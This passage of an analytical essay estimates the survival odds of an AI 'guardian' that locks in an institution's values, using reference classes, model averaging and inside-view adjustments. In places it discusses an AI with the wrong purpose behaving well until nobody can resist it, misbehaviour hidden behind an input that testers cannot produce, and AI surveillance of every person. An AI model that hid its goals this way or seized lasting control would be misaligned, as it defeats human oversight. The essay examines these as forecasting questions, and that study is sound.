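Bayesian model averaging does badly because small differences in accuracy produce huge differences in weight. With 100 examples, a model that classifies 95% correctly gets 17 times the weight of one that classifies 94% correctly. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reports that when none of the models is right, the weights tend to collapse onto a single model, and which model that is can change with a new sample of data. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that weights chosen to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible avoid this problem because they need not approach zero or one.

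The difference would matter once a guardian failed. If the first one fails in year 30, averaging raises the weight on empires from 70% to 99.99%, because a failure at that age is about 4,000 times as likely at the empires' rate as at the species' rate. Every later guardian then gets the forecast for an empire.

Combination treats the weights as the shares of empire-like, species-like and gene-like guardians in a varied population. If the estimator holds her original weights as firmly as if she had already seen ten guardians, the failure raises the empire-like share only from 70% to 73%. Combination is right if guardians vary as firms do, but averaging is right if they are all copies of one design and share one hazard. The estimator has to judge which case applies, and she also has to choose the prior weights and the figure of ten herself.

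### A precedent from AI forecasting

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several reference classes to estimate the chance of another unprecedented event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence. His report on "semi-informative priors" treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have succeeded but didn't. To choose a starting value for the chance that a trial succeeds, he looked at classes such as ambitious goals that a scientific field was seriously pursuing, technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. He weighed them by judgement and settled on 1 in 300 a year, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

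In the simplest version of the model, the 64 failures up to 2020 reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 is 16/380, or about 4%. The ends of Davidson's range give 1.5% and 9%. He also counted trials by research and computing power, both of which had grown much faster than the number of years, and his overall estimate was about 8%.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field's methods for the research organisation RAND. They found that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, so Davidson's 8% by 2036 looks low beside them. The comparison is not quite fair, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to the goal. Sarma and colleagues also say that the field has no resolved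 forecasts to calibrate on, and that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Davidson's method has one advantage over a guardian estimate, because each year without success corrects its starting value a little. After 64 such years, the tenfold gap between the ends of his range shrinks to about 6.5-fold. A guardian has no years of operation to narrow the gap between two people's weights.

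### Tests of forecasting with several classes

Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts comes from questions with quick answers. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies. In one, on private-equity investment decisions, forming a whole reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. The other forecast film revenues by weighting similar films, which is close to the physician's method of weighting similar patients. In a McKinsey interview, *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo says the researchers collected ratings of how similar a film was to 40 others and could forecast its domestic box office from only a poster and a one- or two-line description.

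Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested a similar practice on language models. They used 38 different prompts to put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024. The answers became known in December of that year, after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, they told the model to think of several reference classes, estimate a probability from each, and combine them "weighted by how informative they are about this specific case".

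The forecasts were scored by mean squared error, for which lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. Asking for several weighted classes improved the score by 0.004 over a plain request for a forecast, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved it by 0.011, but this was significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. In the main analysis, the only significant effects came from two prompts that made the forecasts worse, including one with instructions to do explicit Bayesian updating from a prior.

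This is weak evidence against weighting classes, because the models may hardly have changed how they made their forecasts. Their forecasts were on average 13.9 percentage points away from 50% with the reference-class prompt and 13.4 with the plain request. The models are also old by the standards of 2026, and a better one might make more use of the same instruction.

Little of this evidence carries over to a million years. The questions for the language models had answers within about three weeks, and a million years is roughly 16 million times as long. Films also resemble other films much more than a guardian resembles an empire, and a studio can check its similarity ratings against last year's revenues. The private-equity finding probably carries over best, because people who rely on the first few analogies that come to mind will do so over any time span. None of these studies helps an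 estimator choose between a 5% and a 10% weight for genes, the choice that matters most over very long periods.

### Overlapping classes and missing ones

Near-duplicate classes distort every weighting scheme, including equal weights. Billot and colleagues assume that each repeat of a case adds information, so an empire that appears on two lists counts twice. If an estimator adds Ciliberti's 168 empires as a fourth class and gives it the same weight before rescaling as Arbesman's 41, 0.70, the estimated chance of lasting a million years falls from 14% to 8%, although she has learned almost nothing new.

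Classes that share no cases can still be wrong for the same reason, so removing duplicate cases isn't enough. Empires, firms and universities all depend on people who die and need successors. If that is what makes them fragile, and an AI guardian doesn't depend on people in this way, all three are poor guides to its risk. When the estimator treats classes as noisy measurements of that risk, two equally reliable classes whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide only as much information as about 1.05 independent ones.

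A practical remedy is to set the weights in two stages. The estimator first divides the total weight among groups of reference classes that could be wrong independently of each other, such as human institutions, living things and machines. She then divides each group's share among its classes. Adding another list of empires therefore takes weight only from the other classes of human institutions.

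The opposite problem is that the list of classes has no natural end. A guardian might also resemble a religion, a legal code, an immune system or something nobody has thought of. *Forecast combinations* lists choosing which models to include as one difficulty of Bayesian averaging, because the true model may be missing. Classes on an endless list can't all get equal weight, because the weights could not add up to one.

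An estimator can reserve some weight for a "none of these" class, in case none of the reference classes fits. Suppose this class gets 20%, the other three shrink in proportion, and its annual hazard is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1 billion. The chance of lasting 1,000 years then rises from 31% to 39%, and the chance of lasting a million years from 14% to 18%. The estimator also has to choose the ends of that range. Extending the bottom to 1 in 1 trillion raises the million-year chance to 22%, and extending it without limit would make survival under this class almost certain over any period. Anyone who includes such a class should therefore publish its lower limit along with its weight.

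### When the least certain class matters most

Of the reference classes, genes have the weakest data and resemble a guardian least, yet their weight determines the estimate for the very long run. Many people feel that such an uncertain argument shouldn't have so much influence. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends that feeling and recommends weighing several perspectives while limiting how far an uncertain one can move the decision, however extreme its conclusion.

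Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, gives a numerical example in which more uncertain estimates get less weight. Alice is thinking of investing $1,000 in a friend's startup. Her own reasoning about the smartphone market suggests an expected value of $20,000, with a range from $20 to $20 million. Records of angel investors suggest $1,454, and the opinions of two other friends suggest $500. Combining the three geometrically gives a median of $960. If the market estimate rises to $10<sup>50</sup> but also becomes far more uncertain, the median falls slightly, to $896. If the market estimate instead becomes more reliable, so that Alice is 80% sure of at least $10,000, the median rises to $6,569.

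A mixture has no such limit, however unreliable the gene figure is. Capping the weight of genes at 1% would reduce the 100-million-year result from 4.5% to 0.9%, but genes would still determine it.

The argument for a cap is also about decisions. GiveWell says that cluster thinking often leads to a choice without settling what to believe. It can justify refusing to build a guardian when only the gene analogy supports building it. It doesn't justify lowering the probability that the guardian would be as durable as the genes, because that requires a reason related to guardians or genes.

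### The range over all defensible weights

No scheme produces weights that everyone has to accept, so an estimator should report how much the result changes across all the weights a reasonable critic might choose. Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of the influential models of AI progress, and these analyses are even more important for an estimate of a guardian's risk.

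One way to set the weights is to ask several people who disagree, before they see any results, for the lowest and highest weight they would accept for each class. Suppose their answers range from 0.40 to 0.90 for empires, 0.05 to 0.50 for species and 0.001 to 0.20 for genes. Because a mixture is a weighted average, its lowest and highest values occur when two of the weights are at the ends of their ranges and the third brings the total to 1. The lowest result comes from weights of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the highest from 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

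| Weights | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 31% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Equal | 67% | 46% | 30% |
| Scores of 6, 3 and 1 | 41% | 21% | 9% |
| Noisy readings of one rate | 74% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Every case equally similar | 99% | 43% | 10% |
| Hierarchical model | 77% | 44% | 23% |
| Lowest defensible mixture | 11% | 4% | 0.09% |
| Highest defensible mixture | 60% | 35% | 18% |

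Equal weights and equal similarity fall outside the defensible range because both give empires a weight below 0.40. The people who supplied the range would have to decide whether that is a reason to doubt those two schemes or the range itself.

The range shows which claims depend on the weights. The guardian has a 67% to 85% chance of surviving the first century, so it is more likely than not to last that long under any weights in the range. Whether it is more likely than not to last 1,000 years depends on whether empires get more or less than about half the weight. The chance of surviving 100 million years varies by a factor of 200, and it is practically zero if genes get no weight. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the weights, so the estimator should repeat the exercise with other hazards for genes, and with rate averaging, which makes survival for a million years practically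 impossible for every set of weights in the range.

It also helps to calculate the weight at which a conclusion changes. To give a guardian an even chance of lasting a million years, an estimator would have to give genes about 21% of the weight even if she gave empires none. Anyone who expects a guardian to last that long is therefore claiming at least a one-in-five chance that it would be about as durable as the oldest genes, and a critic can ask them to justify that number.

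## Adjusting for what is special about the guardian

The running example uses the failure rates of empires, species and genes to estimate that a guardian has a 14% chance of lasting a million years. Unlike an empire, a guardian could restore a dead general from a backup, but it could also lose its whole army to a single software fault. It may therefore be more reliable than these reference classes in some ways and less reliable in others, so an estimator has to decide whether to adjust the 14%, in which direction and by how much.

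### Combining first, adjusting second

In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Luke Muehlhauser recommends combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, before correcting the result with an inside view. His example is a visitor to San Francisco who picks a Thai restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. The visitor then tastes a fruit containing miraculin, which binds to the taste buds and makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of his sources reflect this, so he should now expect to enjoy the meal less. The correction is easy because he knows how miraculin works and when it wears off.

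The order matters because people who begin with the details of a case tend to neglect the record of similar cases. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a five-step procedure. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates how outcomes vary within it, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. She then judges how well such intuitions usually predict outcomes. The less well they do, the further she moves her estimate towards the class average.

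Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. She thinks she could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of the correlation between her predictions and actual sales. Her corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If she could do no better than chance, she should predict 4,000 for every book.

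An estimator could apply the same correction to a guardian. Averaging the running example's rates on a logarithmic scale gives a hazard of 1 in 3,900 a year. Suppose her reasoning about AI leads her to estimate 1 in 10 million. If she could tell which of two guardians would last longer 80% of the time, the corrected hazard, also calculated on a logarithmic scale, would be about 1 in 430,000, and the guardian would have a 10% chance of lasting a million years. If she could tell only 60% of the time, the hazard would be about 1 in 19,000, and the guardian would have almost no chance of lasting that long. Nobody has ever compared two guardians, so the 80% and 60% are both guesses, and the choice between them changes the hazard by a factor of 23.

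In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have hardly any relevant record. They suggested that predicting a different quantity can sometimes help. For example, the costs of developing different new products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets are much easier. For a guardian, the equivalent might be the ratio of how long an institution lasted to how long its founders said it would. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, a ratio of 1.2%. But few founders wrote down a number, and those who did were probably boasting.

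### Reasoning about causes without numbers

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, rejected starting from a reference class when a case is unlike any before it. He accepted precise calculation where every part behaves predictably, as in plotting the path of the first moon rocket. But when the underlying causes have changed, he recommended picturing those causes and drawing only loose conclusions, without numbers, on questions where the support is mostly on one side.

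Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Human engineers produced that growth, so its speed presumably depends in part on how fast they think. He was confident that progress would speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, but he would not say by how much, or whether the growth would still be exponential.

The failure rate of empires similarly depends on rulers who age, quarrel and need soldiers. An estimator who reasons in Yudkowsky's way can say with some confidence that a guardian won't die of old age and that copying need not corrupt its stored instructions. She can't say whether rivals will overthrow it or whether its purpose will drift, because neither answer to either question has much stronger support. The method therefore shows which way to adjust part of the hazard, but it doesn't give an estimate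 of the risk over a million years.

An outside view can also leave a lot of room for doubt. Asked how surprised he would be if his series of growth spurts didn't continue roughly as before, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

Someone who needs a numerical estimate will have to go further than the weak inside view allows, but can still use that view to check the adjustment. The adjustment has some support if most of it comes from causes on which the reasoning strongly favors one side, but it mostly reflects hope if most of it comes from assuming that the guardian's purpose will never drift.

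### The causes a guardian might escape

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case for a large upward adjustment. Finnveden and colleagues go through the reasons past governments fell and ask whether each would still apply to an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The first is foreign intervention. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a state without invading. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 prompted Japan to take up guns again after almost completely suppressing them. A world government would face no foreign threats. Finnveden and colleagues argue that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They add that the technology for it is recent, so the lack of a world government so far is weak evidence about the future.

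In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky considers competition between societies the cause of instability that technology is least likely to remove, since rivals with equally advanced AI could still attack each other. He suggests that competition might still end if whoever develops advanced AI a few months early gains the equivalent of a several-century lead, if the major powers divide up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space prove much easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident in this thinking. An estimator should therefore remove this cause only in scenarios where the guardian has no rivals.

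The second cause is ageing and death. When a ruler dies, the successor may want something else, but AI systems need not die. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

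The gain is only four years because most dictators lose power in some other way before ageing removes them. If, for example, the average rule lasted 12 years and ending ageing raised it to 16, the yearly hazard would fall by a quarter, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 16. That would be a modest reduction for a guardian that needs to last for millennia.

Sandberg and Caplan may both be right, because they address different questions. Sandberg's figure is about how long a person holds power, which resembles a guardian's risk of being disabled. Caplan's claim is about what happens to a regime's aims when power changes hands, which is closer to a change in the guardian's purpose. An estimator could reasonably make a small adjustment for the risk of being disabled and a larger one for the risk of a change of purpose.

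The causes also interact. A post on Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian states depend on finding loyal successors, but have to expose them to demoralising foreign influences to keep up with their rivals. A world government would therefore make succession easier as well as ending foreign wars. If so, removing both causes helps more than the sum of the separate gains, and an estimator can't just subtract each cause's share of the hazard.

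New technology and social change have also undermined old orders. Farming brought people together in large groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to stop once people have invented every major technology. It might stop sooner if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it. A guardian would have to survive until then, and new inventions are the kind of threat its makers would want it to handle.

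Internal rebellion mostly succeeds when soldiers or officials join it or decline to stop it. If AI systems that share the institution's goals do these jobs, nobody in a key position can defect. A rebellion without defectors would face overwhelming force and close surveillance. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price was falling. A rich society could therefore assign an AI system to watch each person using only a small part of its output.

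Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space without permission. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide trouble for a centralised power but not in a more divided world.

Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters permanently end or wreck civilisation this century. That is about 1 in a million a year, the same as the species rate in the running example, so the risk is small over centuries but large over a million years. Asteroids and volcanoes endanger humans mainly through dust that blocks the sun and kills crops. A guardian with nuclear power and spare copies on several continents wouldn't need crops. If this is right, the estimator should lower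 the species hazard for the guardian's own survival but not for humanity's, because a guardian that survives has still failed if everyone else starves.

### Copies, votes and resets

Human institutions also lose their purpose because they pass it on imperfectly, and a digital system has an advantage here. If each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with seven about once in 2.9 million. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage, and similar methods protect calculations.

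As with the two hard drives, the arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution guard against shared accidents by keeping copies all over the world and replacing any it loses. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Error correction can't stop a guardian's purpose from changing as it learns. Humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, so a new experience can shift those values. If an AI system works the same way, new information could change its goals even if it processes that information without error. The system also has to express its goals in terms of other concepts, so its goals may shift if those concepts change as it learns more about the world.

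Finnveden and colleagues propose several defences. The institution could return AI systems to a tested state as often as possible. For a hard decision, it could start fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot, and a majority vote could cancel out random drift.

A vote doesn't help if the same experience changes every voter. Suppose each system has a 1% chance per decade of drifting, and in a tenth of those cases the cause is an argument that persuades all of them. Voting can remove nearly all the other drift, but a 0.1% chance per decade remains, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. A guardian with that hazard has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

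The institution could avoid dangerous arguments altogether. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could halt philosophy, and even technological progress, to avoid situations that its original values don't clearly cover. But stopping progress would be hard for a guardian whose job is to respond to new threats, unless it could also stop everyone else from creating them.

Testing a guardian is harder than testing the institutions in *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper's argument needs only human-level AI, which makes it easier to instil the right goals, and it assumes that the testers are usually at least as capable as the system they test. The first guardian would by definition be far more capable than its testers. Even testers as capable as the system can miss misbehaviour triggered only by an input that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce, such as the factors of a very large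 number. The proposed remedies are to keep a system under supervision whenever something unprecedented appears and to read its internal computations directly.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to accept complete stagnation could achieve it. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

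All of these figures concern feasibility, so an estimator can't use them as the chance that the actual guardian will last.

### Hanson's doubts

Robin Hanson raised several objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Most of what he said also bears on the argument made by Finnveden and colleagues, though he wasn't replying to them.

Hanson mainly argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AI system would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change. Immortality doesn't bring power either. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, he writes, yet bacteria compete fiercely. He is sceptical that a single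 AI system would suddenly grow powerful enough to take over the world.

Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* explains the idea of rot using the example of software. Programmers keep changing a large program to add features and to suit new hardware. Their changes are haphazard, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, and each further change takes more work. A thorough reorganisation can restore some flexibility for a while, as the emperor Justinian's did for Roman law, but almost every large program is eventually replaced by one written from scratch. Hanson suspects that global governance may be similar. Without outside competitors, its politics can turn to internal conflict, and its members can entrench themselves.

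The resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose solve only part of this problem. Restoring a tested version removes the accumulated patches, but those patches were added because the world had changed, and the restored version faces the same changed world. The longer a guardian lasts, the more it has to teach each fresh copy before that copy can judge anything.

Hanson cites Daepp and colleagues, whose data show that a firm's chance of disappearing hardly depends on its age, and infers rot from other research showing that older firms grow more slowly. Slower growth is not failure, so the evidence from firms does little to support a hazard that rises with age. The study of ageing states by Scheffer and colleagues, which he added to his post later, supports him better. But those states had human officials and successors, and nobody knows whether they aged because of this or because of complexity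 in general.

He also doesn't seem to regard rot as inevitable. He ends by asking whether keeping a system very simple and modular would be enough to prevent it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits he overlooked the scenario he now finds most worrying, a competent world government with bad values.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether an AI system can learn about a changing world without changing its goals. If its goals can be stored in a separate file, error correction protects them and decay affects only its competence. If they can't, learning may change the guardian's goals, as it can for a firm or a legal system, though the guardian has better tools for dealing with this. Current evidence doesn't settle the question, so an estimator should allow for both possibilities.

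### How much of the hazard has to go

If AI removed three quarters of the hazard that empires face, the yearly hazard would fall from 1 in 220 to 1 in 880, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 1% to 32%. The chance of lasting a million years would still be practically zero.

| Share of the empire hazard removed | Hazard per year | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
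| None | 1 in 220 | 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 75% | 1 in 880 | 32% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 1 in 22,000 | 96% | 63% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 220,000 | 99.5% | 96% | 1% |
| All but 1 part in 6,600 | 1 in 1.45 million | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

For the guardian to have an even chance of lasting a million years, only about 1 part in 6,600 of the hazard can remain. Showing that AI removes the main causes of collapse isn't enough, because a minor cause responsible for 1% of past collapses would end the guardian long before then. The list of causes has to be practically complete, and Finnveden and colleagues say that theirs isn't meant to be exhaustive. They use it to show that past instability is weak evidence that stability is impossible, which it does well, but it can't support a hazard thousands of times lower than the historical rate.

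In the running example, the adjustment applies only to the 70% chance that the guardian is like an empire. Removing three quarters of that hazard raises the mixture's chance of lasting 1,000 years from 31% to 52% and leaves the chance for a million years at 14%. Someone planning for the next thousand years therefore has good reason to argue about foreign wars and succession, but only removing almost all of the hazard changes the million-year chance.

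Removing one cause of failure can introduce another. Suppose ending all competition removes 99.9% of the old hazard but adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk that the guardian fails through decay. The total risk is then about 1 in 9,600 a year, and the added risk lowers the guardian's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 96% to 35%.

Advanced AI could also bring on the same dangers faster. Finnveden and colleagues point out that social processes and technological progress cause most wars and shifts of power, and that faster thinking would speed up both. If history ran ten times as fast, the hazard for an empire would rise from 1 in 220 to 1 in 22 per calendar year. A guardian that avoided three quarters of that hazard would still face 1 in 88, which is worse than the unadjusted rate. Anyone who raises the guardian's odds of survival because it is immortal should also state how fast they assume events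 around it will move.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

An estimator may find the case for stability impressive without being sure that it is right. She can then weight the argument by the chance that it is sound, which is the approach of *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Suppose she thinks that the argument has a 30% chance of being sound and of applying to the guardian people actually build. If it is, the guardian has a 95% chance of lasting a million years. If it isn't, she goes back to the running example's 14%:

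$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.14 \approx 0.38$$

The guardian's overall chance of survival depends far more on the 30% chance that the argument is sound than on the 95% chance that the guardian survives if it is. A better design that raised the 95% to 100% would bring the total only to 40%. Raising the chance of soundness from 30% to 50% would bring it to 55%. The total passes 50% when the chance of soundness reaches about 44%.

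A figure like 30% can come from steps that each seem fairly safe. Suppose the estimator gives a 95% chance that the guardian's instructions can be preserved exactly, 80% that its makers instil the right goals, 60% that those goals never drift, 90% that nobody can overthrow it, and 75% that its makers take all the necessary precautions. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeed, the chance that all five succeed is 31%. The drift step has the lowest figure, so it reduces the overall chance most. Finnveden and colleagues call both instilling the goals and preventing drift somewhat less certain than the rest of their argument.

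The guardian's chance of lasting if the argument fails may also need adjusting. If the argument fails because the guardian never had the right goals, the guardian was a failure from its first day and its chance of lasting is zero. If this case accounts for 20 of the 70 percentage points assigned to the argument failing, the estimate falls from 38% to 36%.

Counting the same argument twice causes a larger error. In the running example, species and genes have a combined weight of 0.30. An estimator might have chosen those weights because genes show what accurate copying can achieve, and a guardian could copy itself even more accurately. The 14% would then already include the argument for stability, and adjusting for it again would count it twice. Without the argument, she would have put all the weight on empires, and the chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero. The correct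 total is then 0.30 × 0.95, or 29%, instead of 38%.

An estimator can check whether she has counted the same feature twice by writing down her reason for each reference class's weight before she reads any argument for adjusting the estimate. If "it can copy itself exactly" appears both among those reasons and in an argument for an adjustment, she has to remove it from one of them. Removing it from the weights is usually better, because a reader who rejects the argument can then set its probability of being sound to zero and still have a usable estimate.

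### Whether adjustments improve forecasts

Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedure as a suggestion for better practice and wrote that it had not been systematically evaluated. They had stronger evidence about the errors people make without such a procedure. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically did so more than 25% of the time.

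People were more overconfident about things they knew less about. When they estimated the distance from London to Tel Aviv, the true value fell outside their ranges 15% of the time. For the distance from New Delhi to Peking, which is about the same but was less familiar to them, it fell outside 28% of the time, even though they gave wider ranges. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were not overconfident, because they made similar forecasts repeatedly and soon learned the results. A person estimating a guardian's hazard gets no such feedback and knows far less about guardians than people know about New Delhi.

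Kahneman and Tversky also described how reasoning from the parts of a plan leads people to underestimate trouble. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. If 20 independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%, but each looks unlikely on its own. An estimator who dismisses a guardian's dangers one at a time can make the same mistake. Experts also tend to assume normal conditions without saying so. *AGI and Lock-in* openly assumes an unusual condition, that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

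Hanson has warned that people usually defend an inside view by explaining why their case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom. The guardian really is exceptional, but the owners of many internet companies said the same about their companies. The warning doesn't refute any particular adjustment, but it does suggest assigning a lower probability of being sound to arguments that the estimator finds exciting.

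Muehlhauser offers a favourable example. The speed of individual computer processors had risen for decades, and simple extrapolation implied that it would keep rising. Engineers who understood heat and energy use could see that the trend would run into trouble around 2005, and the rise did stop in 2004.

A researcher working for Muehlhauser later checked the semiconductor industry's own forecasts and reported his findings in the comments on that post. The industry's reports had identified the main physical obstacles well in advance and predicted quite accurately when they would become serious. But he found nobody who had predicted that processor speeds would stop increasing. The reports from 2001 to 2005 still gave figures for processor speed that were far too high, and a big correction came only in 2007. The reports described these figures as targets, which may excuse some of the error.

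So the engineers used causal reasoning to find the obstacle but estimated its effect poorly, even though their field had decades of measurements and well-understood physics. Someone estimating a guardian's risk has neither, and has to judge whether 1/1,000 or 1/6,600 of a hazard will remain.

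## Whether any record constrains the estimate

A critic can move an estimate, such as the running example's 14% for a million years, almost anywhere by changing a weight or doubting an argument. An anchor would limit this movement, because it is an observation that rules out some estimates whatever weights anyone has chosen. To test a candidate anchor, we can ask which estimates nobody could defend after accepting it.

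### The guardian's own record

The most relevant record would be the guardian's own. If its hazard is a constant *h* a year, the chance that it runs for *n* years without failing is $e^{-hn}$, which drops below 5% once *hn* passes 3. A clean run of *n* years therefore rules out hazards above about 3/*n* a year with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disastrous complication can conclude only that the risk is below about 3%.

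Ten years without a failure would rule out only annual hazards above roughly 3 in 10, which nobody had proposed. Ruling out the rate for empires, 1 in 220 a year, would take 660 years without a failure, and ruling out the rate for species would take 3 million. Showing that a guardian has an even chance of lasting a million years would take about 4.3 million years without a failure.

In a mixture of reference classes, a record without failures also lowers the weight on empires, from 0.70 to 0.69 after ten years and to 0.02 after a thousand. But the ratio of the weight on species to the weight on genes stays at about 5 to 1, and the estimate for the far future depends on that ratio.

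Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an observer should conclude who starts with no opinion about the hazard. After a clean run of length $t_0$, the chance of a further clean run of length *t* is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The observer should assign a 50% chance that the system will run for as long again as it already has, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will run a thousand times as long.

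| Clean years so far | Hazards this rules out | Weight of empires | Further million years, mixture | Further million years, no prior opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 3 in 10 | 0.69 | 15% | 0.001% |
| 100 | above 3 in 100 | 0.60 | 19% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | above 3 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | above 3 in 10,000 | practically 0 | 47% | 1% |

After 1,000 clean years the last two columns differ by a factor of more than 400, although both use the same record. The mixture jumps to 46% because the running example has no class between empires and species, so once the record rules out the empires' rate, the next hazard on the list is 1 in a million. If the estimator had moved 0.10 of the weight from empires to a class with a hazard of 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 36%. A record of that length therefore rules out the empires' rate under any reasonable weights, but the estimator's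 belief afterwards depends on which other classes she listed.

Starting from ignorance doesn't settle the matter either, because ignorance can be represented in more than one way. Another standard choice, which leans more towards low hazards, turns the 0.1% into 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such choices can give conflicting advice, and that a cautious upper limit can mislead when used in a further calculation. Suppose that after ten clean years somebody takes 3 in 10 as the guardian's hazard. The guardian then has a 5% chance of surviving the next ten, compared with 50% under Littlewood and Strigini's formula and 97% under the mixture.

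All these calculations assume that a bad guardian would already have behaved badly. A guardian with the wrong purpose might behave well until nobody could resist it. Its first decade would then look the same as a faithful guardian's, so ten years without a failure would not change the odds between the two.

And before anyone builds a guardian, *n* is zero. Whoever decides whether to hand over power has to do it without this record.

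### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Aircraft engineers, who want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, have a similar problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check such a claim by running the system until it fails. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 1 in a billion, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate. A guardian with the same average lifetime would have a 42% chance of lasting a million years, so its builders would need about as much testing, and they would not have 10,000 guardians to test.

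Repairing each fault as it turns up has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run it for 6,380 units of time and could expect 289 more before the next failure. After 130 failures, those figures were 74,364 and 1,054. The total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A guardian with fifty such faults would fail about once a century, and a ten-year trial would have a 90% chance of finding none of them.

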